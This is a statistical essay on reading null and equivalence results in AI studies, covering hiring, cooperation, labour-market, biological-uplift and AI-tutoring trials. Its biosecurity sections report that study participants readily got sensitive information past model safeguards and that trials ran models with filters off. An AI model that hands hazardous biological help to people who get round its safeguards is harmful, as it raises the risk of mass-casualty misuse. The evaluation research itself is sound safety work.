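A few recent experiments on AI have included equivalence tests. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose one hypothetical hiring system from each of eight pairs. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what protections applicants had and what share of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). If applicants want a right of appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are more common.

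The researchers compared this prediction with a rival one, that applicants value such protections partly for their own sake and so would not value them more as errors rose. The rival prediction was of no effect, so they needed a test that could support a null finding. Before examining the data, they registered an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points in the probability that a job seeker chooses a system. They also reported the result for a margin of 3 points.

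| Feature | Rise in probability of choice (points) | Change in that rise as errors go from 10% to 30% | 90% interval for the change | Within ±5? | Within ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Human review from the start, on request | 12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes | Narrowly no |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes | No |
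| Human involved in the decision | 27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No | No |

The result for appeals is a convincing informative null, at least for choices between hypothetical systems. Even at the upper end of the interval, the value of an appeal would rise by only about a seventh as errors tripled. The bias audit passed the same 5-point test on much weaker evidence. The same margin can be too generous when the original effect is small. An audit adds only 6.8 points to begin with, so the data are consistent with its value rising by nearly half.

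Three-sided testing would be inconclusive for human involvement. Its value fell significantly as errors rose, but the interval includes values on both sides of −5, so the fall may or may not be large enough to matter. The fall was not significant in an alternative statistical model, and the researchers sensibly decline to interpret it.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested whether people cooperate less when they believe that one member of their group is an AI. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Groups with the AI label contributed 0.4 tokens less than groups with the human label, with a 90% interval from −3.75 to +2.95. The whole interval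 fell within the equivalence margin of 5 tokens in either direction, so any effect of the label was too small to matter by that standard.

Mutzner and colleagues disclose that they did not preregister their margin of 5 tokens. They had planned to calculate the sample size from a pilot study, but dropped the plan because the pilot effects were so close to zero that they would have needed an unrealistic number of participants. A reader who distrusts the margin can follow Koobs and Koning's approach and use the bound instead, which excludes a fall of more than 3.75 tokens. Mutzner and colleagues describe their margin as 5% of the endowment, but groups typically contributed about 41 tokens, so the margin is 12% of a typical contribution and the bound is 9%. Whether a 9% fall in cooperation is negligible depends on the setting.

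Another reason for caution is that the estimate appears to come from a model that controls for what the participant and the rest of the group contributed in the previous round. If the AI label had already lowered those contributions, the estimate would leave out that part of the effect.

### A precise null without random assignment

The most precise null in this group comes from an observational study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). The study surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including software developers, office clerks and teachers, and linked about 25,000 responses from late 2024 to official monthly records of pay and hours. It then used difference-in-differences, comparing how earnings changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 for workers who used chatbots and for similar workers who did not.

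By the end of 2024, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. The pooled estimates rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2%, and the month-by-month estimates rule out changes larger than 3%. Intervals for single occupations are wider, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, put the bound at 1%, so quoting that figure now overstates the precision of the current estimates.

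The 2025 version reported average time savings of 3%. If those savings made workers 3% more productive, a 2% bound on the earnings effect rules out that employers passed on more than about two thirds of the gain in pay, whereas a 1% bound would have ruled out more than about a third. Humlum and Vestergaard reported a bound but did not choose a margin for what counts as a small effect, so readers have to decide whether 2% is negligible.

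A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. In the hiring experiment, researchers assigned each system's features at random, but in Denmark, workers and employers chose whether to use chatbots. Users already earned more before chatbots arrived (about 9% more if their employer encouraged use). Difference-in-differences removes fixed gaps like this, but it assumes that users' and non-users' earnings would have changed in parallel without chatbots. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster, and the pooled estimates adjust for that trend. If the adjustment is wrong, the true effect could lie outside the 2% bound no matter how many workers the researchers surveyed.

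Humlum and Vestergaard found a clear rise in moves between occupations among chatbot users, which is evidence that their method can detect effects. The null result on earnings also held among daily users and among workers who reported saving more than an hour a day, so light use is a less likely explanation for it.

The comparison cannot detect an effect that falls equally on users and non-users. If employers hired fewer clerks because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had adopted it, both groups would suffer and the difference between them would stay at zero. Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept". They note that the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that almost no non-users reported an effect on their pay. This evidence makes a large general effect unlikely up to the end of 2024, but the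 2% bound does not apply to such an effect. A minister can cite the study to say that chatbot users' pay had barely diverged from that of similar workers, but the claim that AI had no effect on pay in Denmark rests on the weaker, indirect evidence.

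## Trials of AI help with biological tasks and the policy drawn from them

The best-known trials of whether AI helps people with hazardous biological work ended in null findings, and none set an equivalence margin, so readers have to work out which effects the results exclude. Two American studies appeared in January 2024, and a US government agency had cited one of them by July.

### The two studies of 2024

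*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study for RAND, a US policy research organisation. Teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each team either internet access alone or internet access plus one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored each plan's viability on a 9-point scale.

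The p-value of 0.64 comes from comparing only 12 of the 15 teams, eight with a chatbot and four with internet access only. The chatbot teams scored 3.30 on average and the internet-only teams 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. With so few teams, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was at least about 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet-only average.

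The data are therefore consistent with a chatbot raising the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3. A satisfactory plan scores at least 7, so the data are decent evidence that the chatbots did not turn an average team into a competent one, but weak evidence against a moderate improvement. Scores differed far more between individual teams than between the two averages. Two teams with the same chatbot and scenario scored 1.25 and 5.24, although the second skipped a formal review that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

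Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models could not help plan a biological attack, partly because no team produced a satisfactory plan. But only 11 teams had a chatbot, and zero successes in 11 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not raise the risk of an attack, when the study had tested only the ability to write a plan.

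OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a trial with 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each cohort could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet, so each comparison had 25 people per group. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. The trial was small because of cost, time and the safety concern that every participant learns something about making a biological threat.

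On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of biologists' answers by 0.88 and their completeness by 0.82. For students, the increases were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of tests it had run, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without the adjustment.

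OpenAI had good reason to make this adjustment, because five outcome measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 92% chance that at least one reached significance at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, reduces this risk by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001. The correction also guards against a researcher looking at all 50 results and reporting only the favourable one.

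The correction greatly reduces power. With 25 people per group, OpenAI's one-sided test has slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation at the usual threshold, and less than a 10% chance at a threshold of 0.001. The correction is also stricter than necessary here, because the same people produced all the scores and the comparisons overlap. OpenAI wanted the trial to work as a "tripwire" for dangerous models, and it conceded the main objection, that standard methods are designed to prevent false alarms even though a missed danger may do far more harm.

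The Bonferroni correction helps determine which of 50 differences to believe. A regulator would rather know whether GPT-4 helped at all, and OpenAI could have answered that without a correction by naming total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. It apparently did not, so the trial suggests a gain in accuracy, probably larger for biologists than for students, but does not establish its size. "At most" is a claim about the upper end of a confidence interval, which a non-significant test does not support. Walsh thought this conclusion, too, might overstate the results.

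### From "no significant difference" to "no uplift"

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, reported on AI models with openly available weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who downloads them run and modify a model. The agency had to advise whether the government should restrict the release of these weights. The report's chapter on biological and other weapons, *Public Safety*, states that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet.

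The footnote to that sentence cites no supporting study and gives only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold. Five other footnotes in the chapter cite the RAND study, and one of them is attached to NTIA's contrary statement that it "remains unclear" how the weapons-related information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. The chapter's notes do not mention OpenAI's trial, which had reported small positive estimates six months earlier.

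NTIA's unqualified claim did not follow from the evidence. RAND had tested two chatbots from 2023 on one kind of task, and its interval included a moderate gain. NTIA extended the finding to every model available in mid-2024 and to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. RAND's teams had also used chatbots with their safeguards on, and one of the two refused many detailed questions. NTIA explains in the same chapter that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A null finding from a chatbot that refuses to answer is weak evidence about copies that do not refuse, which were the subject of NTIA's report.

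NTIA could accurately have written that the available studies had found no significant uplift but were too small to rule out a moderate one. The agency's advice would not have needed to change, because its *Recommendations* chapter argues that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. NTIA proposes that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option to restrict future models.

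This advice depends on who carries the burden of proof. NTIA says that restrictions should require significant evidence of risk because they would burden the developers and users of open models. It adds that a ban would cut off research that could supply such evidence. Someone can accept both arguments and still consider the RAND study inconclusive.

The weaker part of the advice is its assumption that the government would have time to act. NTIA acknowledges that once a capability appears in an open model, it may be impossible to remove. It recommends watching closed models, which usually gain new capabilities first, and intervening before open models catch up. But it also says the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. When a null result is inconclusive and the harm would be irreversible, a policy of waiting depends on good monitoring, and the sentence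 about "no uplift" made that monitoring seem less urgent than it was.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Both 2024 studies scored written answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people could physically do. They ran the trial for Active Site, a US research nonprofit. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

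The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions, and staff gave them goals but no instructions. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet only (76 people) or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off (77 people). The materials were harmless stand-ins, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

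The researchers registered one primary outcome in advance, whether a participant completed all three core tasks in a sequence that models the making of a virus. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was 0.76.

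This design avoids most of the weaknesses of the 2024 studies, but the result depends on nine people. If two more participants in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

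Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). Only the starting rate came from the data, not the effect size, so these figures avoid the circularity of "observed power".

### Which effects the trial excludes

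Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI has no effect on completion and that it doubles the odds. If the reader learns only that the result was not significant, the probability of "no effect" should rise from 50% to about 60%, given the study's power of 36%. The full result is more informative because the AI group did slightly worse. Four of the nine successes were in the AI group, which is about 2.4 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds. This raises the probability of "no effect" to about 70%. The same split is about six times as probable if AI has no effect as if it triples the odds.

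The confidence interval supports a similar conclusion, since it excludes a threefold rise in the success rate but not a twofold one. A regulator who had set the equivalence margin at a doubling could not rule one out either, because the upper end of the 90% interval is still roughly 2.2.

Whether a doubling matters depends on the threat. If a harm grows with the number of people who can do the work, doubling the success rate doubles the harm, however low the initial rate. If the true success rate is about 6.6% in both groups, researchers would need roughly 360 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. About 110 per group would have been enough if 18.8% had succeeded, as planned.

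The paper's abstract says that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The primary result supports this claim if "substantially" means threefold, but not if it means twofold. The discussion section is more careful and says that the low success rates limited how informative the primary outcome could be.

### The estimate of 1.42

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues supplemented the trial's primary result with a statistical model, chosen after the trial, that combines the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Under the same assumptions, there is an 85.5% chance that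 AI helps at all.

Both intervals have an upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence. The primary interval describes completion of the whole sequence by the people in the trial. The pooled interval describes a single hypothetical task, and it is narrower on a ratio scale because the model uses information from tasks that more people completed. The difference matters to anyone quoting 1.42 as a limit on the danger, because if AI raised the success rate 1.42 times on each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three nearly threefold. The model's own estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

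Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, doesn't distinguish the direct comparison from the model's estimate. Right after giving the success rates of 5% and 7%, it says that the uplift for an average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4. Readers will take this range for the uncertainty around those two percentages, but it matches the interval from the model, and the uncertainty in the direct comparison is much larger.

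Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (one-sided p = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

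Hong and colleagues decided not to adjust for testing several tasks, whereas OpenAI had adjusted. With a Bonferroni correction for five tasks, the threshold would be 0.01, and the result among regular attenders would not meet it. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, more of the AI group than the comparison group had reached that step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead tends to persist in later steps.

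These findings make a modest benefit more likely than no benefit. They cannot replace the primary result, because the researchers had much more freedom in choosing the statistical model and defining the detailed steps than they had over the registered outcome. An official could fairly conclude that the AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat with individual tasks, but that the trial was too small to show whether the models doubled the number who could complete the sequence.

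### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 77 people predicted the results before they came out. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares each group's median forecasts and the researchers' planning assumption with the actual results. The ratios and differences for the forecasters are calculated from the group medians.

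| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | +21.6 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | +15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | +10 |
| Result (95% interval) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. Their predicted differences in percentage points all lie outside the trial's interval for the difference, but their predicted ratios all lie inside its interval for the ratio. The trial therefore ruled out that AI would bring a large share of novices through the sequence within eight weeks, but not that it would double the share who succeed. The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, yet their forecasts implied the ratio closest to the one observed.

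Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small revision was reasonable, and some of it may have been unrelated to the null result. The forecasters learned that AI made no significant difference, but also that novices find this work harder than the forecasters had thought. That difficulty is a reason to lower the estimated risk even if AI doubles the success rate. The forecasters could also see one another's answers by then, which may partly explain why their estimates moved closer together.

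The survey gives a rough idea of how much a positive result would have mattered to the forecasters. They gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% before, when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. They therefore thought a fivefold higher success rate would roughly double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many other things. If half the AI group succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. They expected 7% of the AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat with newer models.

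### Large gains at a computer

In the same month as the laboratory trial, a study of work done entirely on a computer reported a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

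The lower end of this interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, but the two estimates measure different things. This one is a ratio of accuracy on problems, while the laboratory estimate is a ratio of people who completed months of planned practical work in eight weeks. AI could easily have a large effect on accuracy and a small effect on completion if the hardest part of the work is manual skill, or if novices cannot tell which of a model's suggestions are wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest both explanations.

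Together, the two studies support the claim that by 2026 language models helped novices a great deal with biological problems they could solve at a desk, while the help they gave in the laboratory in 2025 was too small or too variable for a trial of 153 people to detect in the primary outcome. An official who cites only the laboratory null overlooks that lack of knowledge is no longer a barrier to novices, but the computer study alone doesn't show that it was the main one.

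Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the measured gain was smaller than what someone could have gained by simply accepting the model's answers. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In 2023, by contrast, RAND's teams had complained about refusals, which sent many of them back to search engines. This difference is another reason not to assume that the 2024 null result applies to newer models.

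### Whether to test hypotheses at all

The smallest laboratory study came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers gave a three-day task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With five people per group, only a difference of at least four people could be statistically significant, so almost any result would have been null.

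The researchers object to formal hypothesis tests because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. The detailed observation they prefer did produce a useful idea that a hypothesis test would not have. An early version of the chatbot gave participants instructions to press buttons that did not exist on the equipment. The researchers inferred that refusing to give instructions for specific equipment might be a useful safeguard.

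This is the right approach for a study of ten people, but the argument does not extend to larger studies. Researchers assign people at random and recruit more of them because people differ. Those differences widen the confidence interval, which shows how much they matter. Success is also measurable if researchers define it in advance and have someone judge it without knowing who used AI, as the 2026 trial did. Measuring uplift requires knowing how many people would have managed without the chatbot, which a detailed account of how they use it cannot show.

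The Los Alamos researchers' objection is much stronger against significance thresholds than against statistics in general. A study can report an interval and describe how people worked without calling the result "significant" or "not significant". Hong and colleagues came close to doing this. They ran a registered test, but their records of individual steps showed more about where AI helped than the test did.

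Their trial also shows a problem with another Los Alamos recommendation, to choose tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI. This works if AI makes a dramatic difference, since even a few successes in the AI group would stand out. But if the help is modest, hardly anyone in either group succeeds, and the comparison has very little statistical power. A task that perhaps a fifth to a half of the internet group can complete would give better evidence of whether AI doubles the success rate. When the full task has to be hard, researchers can compare how many people in each group complete its intermediate steps.

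The Los Alamos researchers also argued that nobody was yet using these studies to make a yes-or-no decision. But OpenAI designed its trial as a tripwire, which is a yes-or-no test, and NTIA had already reported an inconclusive result as showing that no model offered any uplift. Officials will draw conclusions about the size of the effect whether or not researchers calculate it. Publishing an interval next to the description would at least make it harder to cite a study of ten people, or of 12 teams, as proof that the effect is zero.

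## Nulls caused by weak use, contaminated controls and insensitive measures

The biological trials were mostly too small. But even a large trial of a tool with a real effect can produce a null result if few participants use the tool, the control group uses something similar, or the outcome has little room to change. Recent trials of AI tutors illustrate all three problems.

### How low use dilutes an effect

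Most trials of AI tools estimate an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not people used it. If the offer affects only the people who take it up, then

intention-to-treat effect = share of people induced to use the tool × effect on those people

Suppose an AI tutor raises the scores of pupils who use it by 0.3 standard deviations, but only a tenth of the pupils who receive a login ever use it. The average effect of offering the login is then 0.03 standard deviations. A trial with 400 pupils per group has 99% power if everyone uses the tutor, but 7% if only a tenth do. Reaching 80% power with that level of use would take about 17,400 pupils per group.

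Even a very precise null can mislead when few pupils use the tutor they are offered. With 5,000 pupils per group and an estimated effect of 0.03, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.06. That passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1, so the researchers can correctly say that offering the tutor made a negligible difference. To estimate the effect on users, they divide by the share who used it, here 10%, which gives 0.3 with an interval from −0.03 to 0.63, too wide to show whether the tutor helped them.

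Comparing users with non-users doesn't reliably show whether a tool works. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that more motivated pupils might have scored higher anyway, so the gap doesn't establish that Goblins helped.

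Low use is so common that education researchers call it the "five-percent problem", after the rough share of pupils who use a product as directed. According to LA School Report, pupils used another AI tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and about five in a second. They were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

### A tutor that pupils seldom consulted

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, where they could click to open an AI tutor called Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Because the sessions were compulsory, pupils practised for about 30 minutes a week on average.

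The pupils made little use of the tutor. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk".

The programme's estimated effect in the first year was 0.020 standard deviations (95% interval about −0.05 to 0.09), so a district that judged it then would have found a null result. In the second year the estimate was 0.084 (roughly 0 to 0.16). Pupils averaged only 5.7 hours of practice in the first year, compared with 10.8 in the second. At the trial's overall estimate of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour, 5.7 hours would raise scores by about 0.04, but an effect had to be about 0.10 or larger for the first year's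 data to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. The null was therefore weak evidence against the programme. The two years' estimates do not differ significantly, so the apparent improvement may also be due to chance.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger gain of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of participation. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by scaling up the second-year effect, because pupils assigned to the programme spent only about 61% of their terms in remedial sessions. The calculation is legitimate, but pupils left the sessions when their maths improved, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some of the benefit after leaving.

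Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI tutor. The gain per hour of practice was similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, and pupils who chatted more did not gain more once the researchers accounted for how many skills each pupil had mastered. Oreopoulos and Low are probably right to attribute the gains mainly to practice, but the trial provides little evidence about what the tutor could do for a pupil who used it often. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is "ready to go" for keen pupils but that most don't use it as a tutor.

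Other trials suggest that AI tutors can help people who do use them. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomised 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good performance. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. But low use does not explain every disappointing result. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment with a literacy platform in which human tutors increased pupils' use of it but achievement did not rise.

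### Lessons led by teachers

In Sierra Leone, researchers made the AI tutor part of the lesson. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 48 classrooms across 12 schools. Teachers in half the classrooms agreed to build two of their four weekly maths lessons around Gemini, Google's chatbot, for eight weeks. They wrote the opening prompts, had pupils use the chatbot in pairs, and then led a class discussion. According to attendance records, 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours the researchers had requested.

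Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Google also reports a gain of 0.380 for pupils who completed 12 hours, which is roughly 0.258 divided by 69%. This division assumes that a pupil who completed 11 hours gained nothing, and it credits that pupil's progress to those who completed 12. Google's estimate of the gain per hour, 0.016, implies a gain of only about 0.19 for 12 hours.

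Pupils in the Gemini classrooms had started slightly behind. If researchers had not tested the pupils beforehand, the estimate would have been 0.216, which is not significant. The gain was about 0.35 in grade 8, but grade 7 pupils did slightly worse than their comparison group.

Teacher-led use may be part of the reason Gemini helped more in Sierra Leone (0.258) than Khanmigo did in Tennessee (0.084), but the difference has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could be chance (p = 0.15). The trials also used different tests and AI models, and the comparison pupils in Tennessee already had more help than those in Sierra Leone.

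### Control groups that use AI anyway

Researchers can withhold a login from the control group, but they usually can't stop its members from opening a free chatbot at home. Contamination occurs when the control group gets the treatment or something close to it. The measured effect is then the effect on users multiplied by the difference in use between the groups. If 60% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group use AI, an effect of 0.3 on users appears as 0.06.

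In Tennessee, the control grades used Khan Academy for less than a minute a week, so they were barely exposed to the programme. But in 14 of the 18 schools, their teachers used other practice software, which gave many control pupils something similar to the programme's main component. The trial therefore measures the gain over what schools already do. This estimate is useful to a district that already owns such software, but it probably understates the gain for a district that has none.

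Contamination was a bigger risk in Sierra Leone, where many teachers taught both a Gemini classroom and a control classroom. Google had a monitor at every school and recorded only two incidents, in which a control pupil sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. But the monitors generally stayed outside the classrooms. In focus groups, teachers said that Gemini had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics, and one described using it to prepare lesson notes "almost every blessed day". The researchers had told teachers not to use Gemini outside the designated lessons, but a teacher who has learned a better way to explain fractions will probably use it with every class. If that happened, the true effect is larger than the trial's estimate.

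### Unskilled users and outcomes that cannot move

People may also use a tool often but badly. In Sierra Leone, the share of messages from conversations in which pupils mainly wanted solutions fell from about 25% in the first week to 1% by the eighth. A Gemini model did the classifying, so these figures are approximate. A one-week trial would have tested beginners and might have missed a benefit that developed with practice. Pupils who started out better at maths also gained more, by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in their starting score, so a trial that recruited only weak pupils might find nothing.

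An insensitive outcome measure can also hide an effect. If 96% of a control group pass an exam, a tool that halves the failure rate raises the pass rate by only two points. This is a ceiling effect, and because failures are rare, detecting such a small change takes far more participants. The laboratory trial of novices had the opposite problem, a floor effect, because so few people could finish the tasks with or without AI. EGAP describes a third version, in which schools define "on time" so loosely that nearly every pupil counts as punctual, so a programme to improve punctuality can barely raise the measured rate.

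A summary score can also combine changes that cancel out. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district, some of whom had AI support while practising maths. The pupils with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately. A researcher who counted only correct answers could find little difference between the groups, even though the AI had changed how pupils worked.

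### A large effect with hardly any users

Low use should pull an estimate towards zero, so a large effect from a tool that few people used needs another explanation. The University of Maryland got such a result when it tested a course chatbot before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, grouped 30 instructors by course, randomised them, and compared the grades of 2,379 students. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

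The abstract of that version gives only the same-course figure. The abstract of the revised paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds that the fall across all courses was 0.29 and significant only at the 10% level. The same-course comparison is fairer because exam difficulty may vary between courses, but it relies on fewer instructors.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students towards an answer, so for most students it hardly acted as a tutor. Bartanen argues that anyone should have expected a null, and that readers could reasonably dismiss the negative findings for that reason alone.

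A rough calculation supports Bartanen's scepticism. If the all-course fall of 0.29 standard deviations came entirely from the 15% who used the chatbot, the chatbot must have lowered their grades by 1.9 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3% of the class. An effect that large is not believable for a tool that many of them opened only once.

The offer could have affected students who never used the chatbot, for instance if they took it as permission to use ChatGPT for coursework. Dividing by the share of users would then be wrong. Liu and colleagues say readers must take the wider AI environment into account. But chance differences between instructors are at least as plausible an explanation. If a fifth of the variation in grades lies between instructors, and each group has 15 instructors, a gap of 0.29 or more would appear in about one experiment in twelve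 even if the chatbot had no effect. Comparing instructors within similar courses should reduce that risk, though instructors who teach the same course can still mark differently.

Recorded participation in online course activities fell even more, by 0.90 standard deviations in same-course sections. But instructors also decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online, so this measure has the same weakness. The trial is weak evidence that the chatbot harms learning, and a null result would have been equally weak evidence that AI tutoring is harmless.

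| | Tennessee | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers randomised | 53 grades within schools | 48 classrooms | 30 instructors |
| How students met the AI | A click away during compulsory practice | In lessons planned by teachers | Optional, on the course website |
| Use of the AI | Median pupil messaged it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | 69% reached 12 hours | About 15% ever used it |
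| Effect of the offer (standard deviations) | +0.08 in year two | +0.26 | −0.29 (all courses), −0.37 (same course) |

### Checking that a trial could have found an effect

A clinical trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Suppose patients on a new antidepressant improve no more than patients on a placebo. The drug may not work, or the trial may have enrolled people whose symptoms were too mild to improve much. To find out, researchers can include a positive control, a third group that takes an established antidepressant. If this group does no better than the placebo group either, the trial probably could not have detected a benefit from the new drug.

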